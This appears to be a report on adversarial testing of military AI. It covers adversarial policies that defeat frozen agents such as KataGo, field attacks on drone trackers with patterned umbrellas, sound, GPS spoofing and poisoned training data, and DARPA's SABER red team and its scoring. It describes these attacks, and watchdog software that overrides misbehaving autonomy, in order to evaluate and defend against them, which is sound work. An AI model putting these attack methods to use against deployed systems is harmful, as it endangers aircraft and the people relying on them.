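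The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. These are not accident rates, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to failures and the program then made the encounters more dangerous. Lee and colleagues cite other studies in which ACAS X had a near-collision in about one in 5,700 of nearly six million randomly generated encounters, compared with one in 4,600 for TCAS.

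Several failures depended on timing. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction, and in some runs the aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay. A pilot told to climb was by then below the other aircraft, so climbing brought the two closer together.

The most useful failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X co-ordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction, so they kept getting closer without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, which makes it a good check on the method, since the program found it without any information about the design.

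Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side, searching once for encounters in which only ACAS X failed and once for those in which only TCAS failed. Each search started from 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each encounter. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of the 27,000 runs in the first search, and TCAS alone failed in 39 of the 27,000 in the second. The same technique would suit the CCA, whose mission software may change very often. Testers could run the old and new versions together and look for situations that only the new one handles badly.

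The probability term works better for accidents than for enemy action. The two-aircraft tests used a model of ordinary air traffic built from radar records, in which violent manoeuvres are rare. An enemy pilot may choose a manoeuvre because it is rare. A red team could keep the search but score each move by the enemy's aircraft losses, fuel use or risk of detection instead of its probability, though these scores would be guesses.

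Testers can also restrict the search to attacks that nobody would notice. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) looks for sensor errors that a drone's integrity monitors would accept as normal but that badly damage the mission. An enemy would want something close to this in the case of the two jets that patrolled the wrong area of sea without setting off an alarm.

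### An opponent trained against one agent

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to defeat a particular agent. Researchers freeze the trained agent, usually called the victim, so that it stops learning. They then train the opponent against it by reinforcement learning, rewarding the opponent for winning, and count how often the finished opponent wins. Because the victim no longer changes, the opponent can treat it as a fixed part of the environment. This method doesn't require a model of which events are probable.

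The win rate sets a lower limit on how vulnerable the victim is. If *w*(*a*) is the probability that opponent *a* wins, the victim's worst case is the maximum of *w*(*a*) over all possible opponents. No opponent the researchers train can have a higher probability of winning than that maximum. A measured win rate of 86% therefore means that the worst case is at least about 86%, whereas a rate of 5% may only mean that the search was poor.

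*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method with simulated two-legged robots. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker to a finish line. The attacker could observe the runner's actions without limit but could not see inside its neural network. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, although it never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over untouched.

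When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time, which shows that strange behaviour alone was not enough and that training had found a particular kind that made this runner fail.

Each adversarial opponent trained for about eight hours on four processor cores and received under 3% as much practice as its victim. Retraining the runner against the blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new blocker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first had before the retraining, by tripping the runner up. The runner retrained only against the adversarial blocker also lost its ability to deal with ordinary blockers.

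### Go programs and three attempts at defence

The runner was a poor athlete by human standards, so better training might have removed its weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read its internal values.

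The researchers' first opponent got the Go program KataGo to end games by passing before it had secured enough points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack. The researchers then attacked the patched program and found a more serious weakness. A new opponent got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the best human level, although it lost to human amateurs. Training the new opponent took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

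Giving KataGo more time per move helped only partly. Go programs look ahead by examining possible positions, which researchers count as "visits". The 97.3% figure was for 4,096 visits a move. With ten million visits a move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

Enemies will rarely have a copy of the exact software they want to beat, so it matters whether an attack works on other programs. Without retraining, the opponent won only 6.1% of its games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against another, ELF OpenGo. But one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack by studying the game records and used it to beat Leela Zero. He also won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that someone else was running online. An air force might likewise find a weakness in its own imitation of an enemy's agent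 and teach pilots to exploit it.

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. This defeated the original attack, but after the opponent trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against a May 2023 version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) then tested this defence on later versions, along with two other defences.

| Defence | Against the original attack | Against newly trained attacks |
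|---|---|---|
| Add attack positions to the training | Defended well | Lost 65% of games at 4,096 visits (December 2023 version) and 56% at 65,536 (May 2024 version) |
| Alternate attack and retraining for nine rounds | Lost only a few per cent | Lost 81% at 512 visits to an attacker starting almost afresh, but only 4% at 4,096; lost 42% at 65,536 to the last attacker in the series |
| Use a different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% at 512 visits | Lost 78% at 65,536 visits |

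None of the defences stopped new attacks, and most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Humans see these variations as nearly the same trick, but each retrained program seemed to learn to counter only the versions it had trained against. The nine-round defence did make attacks harder, however. The attacker trained almost from scratch stopped improving when KataGo used more look-ahead. Even a partial defence like this could help a lot against an enemy who can watch only a few dozen real patrols.

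Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this idea on the fighting game *Street Fighter* and finds little benefit. Exploiters, each trained to beat one frozen agent, beat independently trained agents 96% of the time from one side of the screen and 91% from the other. They beat agents from a league of varied opponents 94% of the time from both sides. A fighting game is quite different from air combat, but it also has two opponents manoeuvring in real time.

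### What could an opponent exploit in the AlphaDogfight winner?

DARPA set up the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether software could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). Eight teams flew simulated F-16s in one-against-one dogfights. In the first round they faced five enemy programs written by the organisers (Host, *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2020). On 20 August 2020 an agent from the defence contractor Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the trials.

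This was a remarkable result for 2020, but the pilot had five fights to find a weakness, whereas the adversarial blocker had 20 million time steps of practice. Nobody appears to have published a similar attack on Heron's agent, so analysts have to infer its possible weaknesses from the rules and from how it flew.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the runner-up's designers, describes the contest's rules. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree-wide cone in front of the nose. Damage per second was (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500, which rises from zero at 3,000 feet to one at 500 feet. An aircraft that went below 1,000 feet lost. Each agent received the opponent's position, speed and attitude without sensor noise.

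Heron's agent won by flying straight at its opponents and shooting, which fighter pilots do not usually do, according to GTRI, the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Such shots require very accurate aim because the scoring cone is only about 17 feet across at its near end and 105 feet at its far end. Two jets approaching each other at 400 knots each would pass through the scoring range in under two seconds. An enemy who could throw off the agent's position estimate by a few dozen feet might make many of these shots miss. The contest had no such errors, so the agent had never needed to cope with them.

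A trained opponent might also discover that the agent always accepts a head-on pass. The opponent could then offer one, turn away just before coming into range, and try to gain a better position while the agent turned round. Or it could start the pass close to the altitude limit and try to draw the agent below 1,000 feet. The one-against-one format also excluded the simplest tactic, in which the agent attacks one aircraft head-on while a second approaches the agent from behind.

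A dogfighting agent would arguably be harder to confuse than the robot runner, though it could still be vulnerable. Gleave and colleagues got much weaker results in a sumo game between four-legged robots, where the attacker could vary 15 numbers that the victim observed, than in the two-legged version, where it could vary 24. The contest's simulator described an opposing F-16 in about 13 numbers, and the laws of flight restrict how they can change, so an enemy aircraft couldn't use anything like the contorted positions that confused the runner. The Go opponent, however, beat KataGo with legal moves that KataGo badly misjudged, and an aircraft also has many possible maneuvers.

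Other dogfighting agents have learned habits that depended on the opponent they trained against. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) trained an agent against a scripted opponent, then tested it from 400 random starting positions against eight versions of the script. The agent did well overall, but its performance fell sharply against some versions. The biggest factor was a rule that kept the opponent from flying too low. The agent had learned to exploit this rule to win, and a real enemy might not follow it.

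### Attacks on newer agents

Air-combat agents have improved since then, but their published tests still mostly measure average performance. In *Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat* (2025), an agent trained against copies of itself won over 75% of simulated fights against humans on average. KataGo had a far better record against humans, and that record did not reveal its weakness to the ring trick. *Augmenting the Robustness of Tactical Maneuver Decision-Making* (2025) trains a dogfighting agent against a deliberately varied set of partners and reports a large gain in robustness. The *Street Fighter* results are a reason not to rely on that gain until the agent has been tested against a freshly trained exploiter.

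There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers froze an air-combat agent and trained an opponent to beat it, though such tests may well exist in secret. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) describes robustness in uneven fights and transfer to real aircraft as still unsolved in the open literature.

*ASGARD* (2026) attacks learned drone controllers more directly, by altering their commands for pitch, roll, thrust or overall strength. The attacker needs access to the drone's internal signals, so the threat model is an intruder already on board. The paper also compares two defences, both trained only on pitch attacks. Against the other three kinds of attack, drones with the older defence, from *ARMOR* (2025), finished 49% of their missions and crashed in 35%. Drones with the new defence finished 77% and crashed in 7%.

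The averages hide a large difference between attacks. Under attacks on roll, the older defence completed only 18% of missions and crashed in 81%, but it completed 80% when the attacker changed the strength of the commands. A test team that had tried only attacks on command strength would have rated the defence much more highly.

*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) trains an attacker to decide when to interrupt a simulated quadcopter's control signals. The attacker received either noisy estimates of the drone's state or its position without its speed, since a real jammer outside the drone might have only this much information. The drone failed in every run, but it also failed in every run against two much simpler attackers, one of which interrupted the signals at regular intervals. The trained attacker did better only on a measure of timing, so the failure rate alone would not have justified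 the effort of training it.

The failure rate also doesn't always reflect an attack's effect. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), drones flew among obstacles under simulated deception of their satellite navigation. The attack was too subtle to set off integrity checks, and the drones could still reach their destinations. Its main effects were less efficient routes and errors in where the drones perceived the obstacles to be.

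Attackers may not need to control an opponent to make a system fail. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does it with agents that are officially neither friend nor opponent. Simple retraining gave the victim poor protection. A defence called PATROL worked when there was one attacker and one victim with directly opposed aims, and the defender already knew about the attacker's agent. It stopped working when the attackers retrained and their number changed. A military aircraft over a busy sea would have many neutral aircraft around it, and an enemy could disguise its own among them.

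*AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026) argues that military autonomy research should stop treating resistance to noise and faults as enough and prepare for opponents who adapt. The robot runner's results support this argument.

### Random, boundary and adversarial search

A simulator can automate random sampling, boundary testing and adversarial search, at very different costs.

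| Search | Cost | Coverage | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Very many runs if failures are rare | Ordinary conditions, in proportion to how often the model produces them | Estimating a failure rate |
| Boundary | Fewer runs, concentrated where behaviour changes | The variables that testers chose to vary | Mapping the limits of safe performance |
| Adversarial | Often few runs per failure, but a new search for each version | Whatever the search is drawn towards | Showing that an enemy could cause a failure |

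Lee and colleagues compared random sampling with adversarial search on a laptop, giving each the same amount of time. The adversarial search found more near-collisions the longer it ran, while random sampling found none at any of the time limits they tried. But only random sampling could have produced the figure of one near-collision in 5,700 encounters. An air force would need that figure to decide whether ACAS X was safer than TCAS.

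Boundary testing can save a lot of work if software that passes a hard test will also pass easier ones, because testers can then skip the easier tests. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) examined eight self-driving programs and found that they could pass a dangerous case and then fail a less dangerous one. If CCA software is similar, testers who examine only the limits of its performance may miss failures well within those limits.

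Once an adversarial search finds one attack that works, it gains little by finding another, so it can miss other failures. This happened in Go, where most of the attacks used rings. Tseng and colleagues started from a much earlier version of the attacker and found a quite different attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. A red team could look for different failures by running several searches from different starting points and penalising any that rediscover a known one.

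It makes sense to begin testing an aircraft with adversarial searches, because a serious failure will change the design and make any statistics already collected obsolete. Random sampling is more useful once the software is stable. Testers should repeat the searches after each major update, and eight hours of computing is short enough to fit even a daily release. A full search against an air-combat agent would probably take much longer than one against a robot runner, because the air-combat simulator is slower and the agent is more capable.

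### Failures that exist only in the simulator

The main objection to automated search is that it may find flaws in the simulator rather than in the aircraft. A program rewarded for causing failures will exploit any error in the simulated physics or rules, because it can't distinguish such an error from a flaw in the aircraft. Designers could then spend months fixing a failure that would never happen in the air.

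The problem largely doesn't arise in Go, because the program's board and rules are the real ones. This is a large part of why the KataGo results are convincing, but it also limits what they show about aircraft. Even in Go, KataGo's early passing was a blunder only under the scoring rules that computer programs use. Human players would normally have agreed that the attacker's scattered stones were dead and awarded KataGo the game.

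The ACAS X simulation unrealistically assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. It also left out the early traffic warnings that real pilots get, so Lee and colleagues thought some of the sudden manoeuvres the search found were even rarer in reality than in their model. In one case, they could not explain how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions.

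Testers usually check a failure found in simulation by replaying it under more realistic conditions. They can save the sequence of disturbances and run it first in a more detailed simulator, then on the real flight computer with simulated sensor data, and finally in the air. The earlier stages should rule out most false alarms before a flight test is needed. In a flight test of a near-collision, the pilots can keep the aircraft safely apart in altitude while the software receives data showing them at the same altitude.

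Testers can't replay a simulated failure exactly in a flight test, because they can't reproduce the same wind, so they need to know how sensitive the failure is to small changes. If it disappears when the intruder turns half a second later, an enemy probably couldn't use it reliably. A failure that persists through small changes in timing, speed and wind is a more serious weakness and a better candidate for a flight test. Simulation is well suited to this check because testers can run a thousand slightly different versions with little effort.

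Engineers can also start with real flights and move to simulation. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes Surrealist, a tool that recreates real drone tests in a simulator and then generates harder versions of them. Starting from a real flight gives some assurance that the simulation matches the basic situation, though less as the new versions differ more from that flight.

Behaviour learned in simulation can transfer to real hardware, at least on small aircraft. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) trained pursuers and evaders in simulation against mixtures of frozen opponents, then flew them on two real quadcopters, each ten centimetres across, with no further training. Some of the 42 flights were against manually controlled opponents. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to fly an attacker trained in simulation against a real agent.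 But a jet fighter carries far more sensors, and its mistakes have more serious consequences.

The US Air Force already moves its air-combat agents through similar stages. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes moving agents from a digital test environment to the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot, and then to uncrewed aircraft for final validation. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying another converted F-16. Testers could also take adversarial policies through each stage, alongside the agents those policies are meant to beat.

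Replaying failures removes false alarms but doesn't reveal failures that the simulator can't produce. If every simulated camera has a clean lens and perfect focus, the search will never find a mistake caused by glare off the sea. Testers have to look for such failures outdoors with real sensors.

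## Field attacks on sensors, links and trained models

Attackers have much less control outdoors than in a simulator. Glare can hide a painted pattern, the target moves, and a hill may stand between a jammer and the aircraft. DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme aims to find out how well attacks on trained models work in such conditions. Its red team is to attack ground vehicles and small rotary-wing drones that could enter service within one to three years, according to DARPA's *SABER*. The programme does not include jets, but a CCA also depends on sensors, radio links and probably trained models.

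### What nobody had shown outdoors

Researchers have fooled trained models many times, but DARPA argues in its case for SABER that nobody has "practically demonstrated" these attacks in operational settings, meaning against military systems in the conditions where soldiers would use them.

DARPA has made stronger and weaker claims about how little is known of the security risks of battlefield AI. An early notice, copied by SAM Daily (2025), described the risks as "unknown". On the SABER programme's web page, they are "largely unknown". The speaker in Tech Briefs' *Meet SABER*, a DARPA video, says only that the work has "not been thoroughly demonstrated" in an operational context. The weakest claim is the easiest to defend because secret tests may exist and researchers have now fooled real drones in flight.

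The Pentagon's manual on testing AI had called for counter-AI techniques since December 2024, but testers lacked the means to follow it. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the SABER programme, lists the shortages in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a set of slides for prospective bidders: no test range for such work, no adequate tools, no tested tactics and no proper guidelines for certifying an AI red team.

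Laboratory researchers often give themselves a copy of the model and full control over the image it receives. An enemy would first have to obtain that access, according to DARPA's call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). The enemy would then face changing light and weather, movement on both sides, and whatever processing the sensor does before the image reaches the model.

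DARPA therefore treats laboratory success rates as an upper bound on what the attacks would achieve in practice. This is reasonable for a single attack, but an enemy can combine attacks that laboratories usually study separately, for instance by jamming the operator's link before showing the drone a decoy. The enemy's overall chances are therefore not necessarily lower outdoors.

### Stickers, an umbrella and a loudspeaker

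Bastian's slides cite a well-known experiment from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), in which Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A trained classifier misread the sign in all the laboratory pictures and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. But the classifier was given pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a vehicle has to find the sign first. In 2018 the group attacked a detector, which both finds and names signs. It missed the doctored sign in more than 85% of frames indoors, but the stickers worked in only 63.5% of frames outdoors.

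These figures count the frames in which the software made an error, but they don't measure how the errors affected the vehicle's movement. A drone could misread six frames in ten and still follow its target using the other four. In more recent work, researchers have measured how the aircraft flew.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on drones that follow a person at a set distance. These drones commonly judge distance by how large the person looks to the camera. When the person opens an umbrella printed with a particular pattern, the tracking software underestimates the person's size, and the drone flies closer to compensate until somebody can net it or it hits the umbrella. The paper concentrates on ranges under 20 metres, which are typical for consumer drones following people.

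The attack always succeeded on a drone that the researchers had built, running a model they knew completely. They also tried it on three commercial drones whose software they could not inspect. These flights started about 2 or 12 metres away, and the reported crash rates were 60% and 80%. Success could fall to 18.2% when the researchers used a pattern on a model other than the one they had designed it for. The attack may therefore fail more often if an enemy guesses wrong about the software.

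Sound can also disrupt tracking by disturbing the motion sensors in the motorised mount that steadies a drone's camera, as *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) shows. The picture drifts, and the tracking software may lock on to a different person nearby. In simulation, the tracker switched to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials and lost its target in another 18.6%, a combined success rate of 93.6% for the attack.

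The 95.5% success rate in real trials combines bench tests with flights, so it doesn't show that the attack works as well in flight as in simulation. In flights against a commercial drone with closed software, the tracker switched to the wrong target in 60% of attempts. The threat model also favors the attackers, who owned an identical camera mount and could watch the drone and both people throughout. The most reliable version of the attack needs a device fixed to the drone beforehand, and a person who can do that during maintenance could also tamper with the drone in many other ways. Li and colleagues also describe remote versions, but leave crowded scenes for later work.

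These experiments partly fill DARPA's gap, since the aircraft were real and the attackers could not read the commercial software. Conditions were still very different from those on a battlefield, because the researchers chose the place and time and nobody tried to protect the drones.

They apply even less to a jet. An umbrella one metre wide at 12 metres fills as much of a camera's view as an object more than 400 metres wide would at five kilometres. A zoom lens makes up some of the difference. Infrared sensors and radar, however, don't register printed colours. An enemy aircraft would more likely use crude changes to its heat or outline than a fine pattern. Bastian's slides show a notional attack of this sort, with decoys and camouflage meant to fool an infrared target-recognition system.

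### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning, or tampering with the data a model learns from, happens before the mission. DARPA's first notice about SABER, copied in GovernmentContracts.us' *Future Program* (2025), cites *Poison Frogs!* (2018), in which Ali Shafahi and colleagues attacked a model that tells dogs from fish. In each of 1,099 trials, they added one doctored but correctly labelled picture to the training data, and the model then misclassified a test picture they had chosen in advance. Its overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, so a tester who checked accuracy alone would probably have missed the attack.

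This case was easy because the researchers knew the model's internals and retrained only its last layer. When they retrained the whole network, they needed dozens of doctored pictures and still failed fairly often.

An enemy also has to get the doctored pictures into the training data. Suppose the enemy has a 30% chance of breaking into a supplier's picture store, the pictures then have a 50% chance of passing the supplier's checks and a 60% chance of being used for retraining, and the resulting flaw has an 80% chance of affecting a mission. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps worked, the whole attack has about a 7% chance of success (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8). A laboratory study that tested only the last step would report 80%. But the enemy can try several suppliers, and a single success could reach every aircraft that receives the update.

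DARPA's call for bids gives the example of an attacker who tampers with retraining data so that a model performs worse in one particular environment but still performs well on test ranges. Test flights at the range would not reveal this. When bidders asked whether the blue team would definitely train on the red team's poisoned data, DARPA promised to test poisoned data pipelines but did not guarantee that the blue team would use the data, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Leaving this open is more realistic, since part of what needs testing is whether the blue team would reject the data.

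Frequent retraining gives an attacker more chances. The final experiment of RACER, a DARPA programme for fast off-road vehicles, was held at Fort Irwin in California partly to show that engineers could retrain the programme's models quickly for new terrain, according to Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS*. In a question to DARPA, one bidder assumed that RACER would supply SABER's ground vehicle, and DARPA did not dispute this in its answer.

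### False positions and jammed links

In June 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues from the University of Texas transmitted false GPS signals from more than half a kilometre away to a small helicopter drone hovering at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so the autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot had to step in before it hit the ground. The drone used civilian GPS, which has no encryption. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to forge, although an enemy can still jam them.

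A hovering drone is easier to deceive with false signals than a fast jet. A jet at 400 knots covers about 200 metres every second, and the attacker has to track it closely enough to keep the false signals consistent with its motion. The jet's own motion sensors can also help expose a large, sudden jump in its reported position. A slow drift is harder to catch and could be enough to shift where the jet patrols.

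The RACER vehicles navigate by the terrain around them, without GPS. An attacker would therefore gain little by sending them false satellite signals, but might gain a lot by making their sensors detect false terrain.

Jamming depends on geometry, which is easy to overlook in indoor tests. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a supervisor is 40 kilometres from the aircraft and an equally powerful jammer is 10 kilometres from it, the jamming arrives 16 times as strong as the supervisor's orders. If the jammer is 80 kilometres away, the jamming is only a quarter as strong. Directional antennas, hills and radios that change frequency can alter these ratios greatly. A report that a link "survived jamming" means little without the distances and power levels.

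In June 2025, drone makers working for a Pentagon unit spent four days in Alaska trying to fly prototype attack drones into programmed targets while soldiers tried to stop them with electronic equipment. The New York Times reported that one drone missed by about 80 feet, another nosedived at launch and another hit a mountain. Prototypes also crash without jamming, so testers would have to fly the same missions with the jammers switched off to learn how much the jamming contributed.

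The usual response to a jammed link is to give the aircraft more autonomy, which moves the weak point from the radio to the model. According to Bastian, SABER's drones are to come from work on hardening drones against electronic warfare, in which AI lets the drone finish its mission without direct human control. Once the link is lost, no supervisor can see the camera feed, so a decoy that a person would quickly recognise may be enough to fool the model.

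### One team for four kinds of attack

SABER's red team combines physical attacks, such as decoys and printed patterns, with electronic warfare, computer break-ins and attacks designed around the model. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said the Pentagon hadn't fully explored "how an adversary can combine these things". He told SIGNAL Media, in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data and links around it.

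In SABER, every attack has to work through the AI. The red team may break into a computer to alter the sensor data a vehicle steers by, but it may not take over the steering directly or attack the blue team's command posts. HACMS was almost the opposite, because its attackers tried to escape from the camera software and nobody assessed whether the camera's model was any good. SABER's limits also mean that it can't show whether the AI is the weakest part of a vehicle, since an enemy could attack another part, such as an unsecured radio.

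SABER covers models that interpret data, such as those that detect objects or classify terrain. It excludes generative AI and does not provide for training an opponent against learned tactics, so it would not cover the decoy trick against the two patrolling jets. It still fills a need, because Bastian found that industry's red teams were working on language models instead of the older kind of machine learning found in weapons. The standards agency NIST has a similar emphasis, and its latest draft guide to attacks on machine learning, announced in November (NIST, 2026), concentrates on AI agents.

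Companies supply the attack techniques, which one of them combines into a common toolkit. A government team then carries out the attacks. The team may include military operators and researchers from national laboratories and university centres. Other research groups lend their vehicles and act as the blue team.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Programme months | 5–13 | 14–22 |
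| Target | Off-road ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras, perhaps thermal |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed towards a goal | Share of missions completed |

Each exercise lasts nine months, with week-long experiments in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and introduces the new tools in the other three.

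How much the red team knows will vary. The call for bids says the team won't be given passwords, planted backdoors or copies of the model in advance. But in its answers to bidders, DARPA promises to test several levels of access, from white-box down to "hidden-box", which usually means the attacker can't see the model's answers. Both statements can be true if the team has to gain access in some experiments and starts with it in others. A success rate from SABER will be hard to interpret unless the level of access is reported with it.

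The design has a weakness as a test of Bastian's hypothesis that a team with the new techniques will assess AI more effectively than a team without them. By month 9 the red team will also have spent eight months getting to know the vehicle, and might have improved even with its old tools. A second team that arrived in month 9 with the same knowledge of the vehicle but only the old tools would separate the two effects.

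SABER also excludes work to make the blue team's vehicles more robust, although the red team will share its findings. HACMS produced its best evidence when the same attackers tried again on the rebuilt aircraft, and SABER has no such stage.

### A score for the attackers

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with a single number:

*R* = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

*P* is the share of the vehicle's performance left after the attack. If a vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour undisturbed and 16 under attack, *P* is 0.8. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, scaled to lie between zero and one. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one and express how much *P*, *T* and *C* each matter. An attack scores a higher *R* if it leaves less performance, takes less time or costs less.

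The weights aren't public, and DARPA may change them between exercises. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, for example, an early attack with *P* = 0.8 and *T* = *C* = 0.6 scores *R* = 1/0.70, or 1.43. If the team improves until all three are 0.5, *R* rises to 1/0.50, or 2.0. That 40% increase is DARPA's goal for month 9, after goals of 10% for month 3 and 20% for month 6.

The team could reach the same score in less useful ways.

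| Attack | *P* | *T* | *C* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early attack | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.43 |
| Better in every respect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| No more damaging, but three times as fast and cheap | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.00 |
| Does nothing, instantly and for free | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.00 |

Nobody would submit the extreme case in the last row, but it shows that the formula has no minimum level of damage. DARPA wants the score to encourage a range of options instead of one best attack. A cheap attack that slows every vehicle by a fifth could well matter more in a war than an expensive one that stops a single vehicle. A commander would still need to see *P*, *T* and *C* separately.

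The slides also present 1/*R* as a "proxy measure for operational security risk", which appears to be backwards. In the example, 1/*R* falls from 0.70 to 0.50 as the attacks get better and the danger to the vehicle grows. *R* would be a more natural measure of risk.

The other difficulty is how the slides score the drone. They define *P* as performance with the attack divided by performance without it, but for the drone they divide the mission failure rate under attack by the success rate without one. If a drone completes 90% of its missions without an attack and a weak attack cuts this to 72%, it fails 28% of the time, and *P* is 28/90, or 0.31. If a strong attack cuts it to 18%, *P* is 82/90, or 0.91. A lower *P* should mean a more effective attack, so the strong attack gets the worse score. In the call for bids, published the same day, DARPA divides the success rate under attack by the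 success rate without one, which gives 0.8 for the weak attack and 0.2 for the strong one. The programme will presumably use that version.

A week of flying may also be too short to measure the drone's success rate well. Suppose an attacked drone would complete half its missions in the long run, and the team flies ten. About 89% of the time, it will complete between three and seven of them. If the drone completes 90% of its missions when not attacked, those results would put *P* anywhere from 0.33 to 0.78. With *T* and *C* both at 0.5, *R* would range from 2.4 down to about 1.6, so luck alone could produce a larger change than the 40% goal.

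### Contracts, and no results yet

Publicly known contracts with three companies total about $12.6 million. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million, according to the contract tracker BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract and said it was leading the development of physical attacks. HigherGov (2026), another contract tracker, counted 51 bids.

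No results were public by early December 2026. The BAE and Lockheed contracts date from 1 February. If the programme's schedule runs from that date, the ground exercise began in June and its third experiment was due in November. The drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. Kitware's later announcement suggests that these dates may have slipped.

The public may never see much of the outcome, because participants in the exercises need a secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication. The intended users inside the government include US Cyber Command and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation.

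## Test flights with misbehaving software and live opponents

On 20 July 2023, testers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida flew a small drone, an Osprey MK III, with software that engineers had written to misbehave. The drone took off under human control from Duke Field, north of the main base. Its operators then switched to the onboard autonomy, which flew it towards the edge of its permitted airspace. A second program, the watchdog, ran between the autonomy and the autopilot. Each time the drone was about to cross the boundary, the watchdog cut off the autonomy and sent the drone to a safe point, according to King's *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward*, an official Air Force account.

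The Air Force was setting up a service in which companies and researchers could quickly fly unproven software with other aircraft nearby. Nobody can guarantee that such software will work correctly, so the Air Force needed evidence that the watchdog would keep the drone safe when the software misbehaved. Because waiting for a genuine fault could have taken months, the team tested a deliberate one in five flights over three days, for a total of 2.7 hours.

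Two years later, in August 2025, the seven-foot, 50-pound drone carried another company's software for the first time, a package for estimating its position without GPS, as King (2025) reports in *Autonomy Proving Ground advances with first alternative navigation flight*.

### The same watchdog at Edwards

The watchdog is part of a system called Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments (TACE), which Johns Hopkins University developed. Testers at Edwards Air Force Base in California first flew TACE in February 2019, on a drone small enough to launch by hand. According to Thuloweit's *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*, the watchdog would step in if the drone came too close to another test aircraft, left the airspace, or lost contact with the ground. It would then stop the autonomy's commands and make the drone circle at a preset location. During the three days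 of flights, the watchdog turned the drone back as it approached a virtual border.

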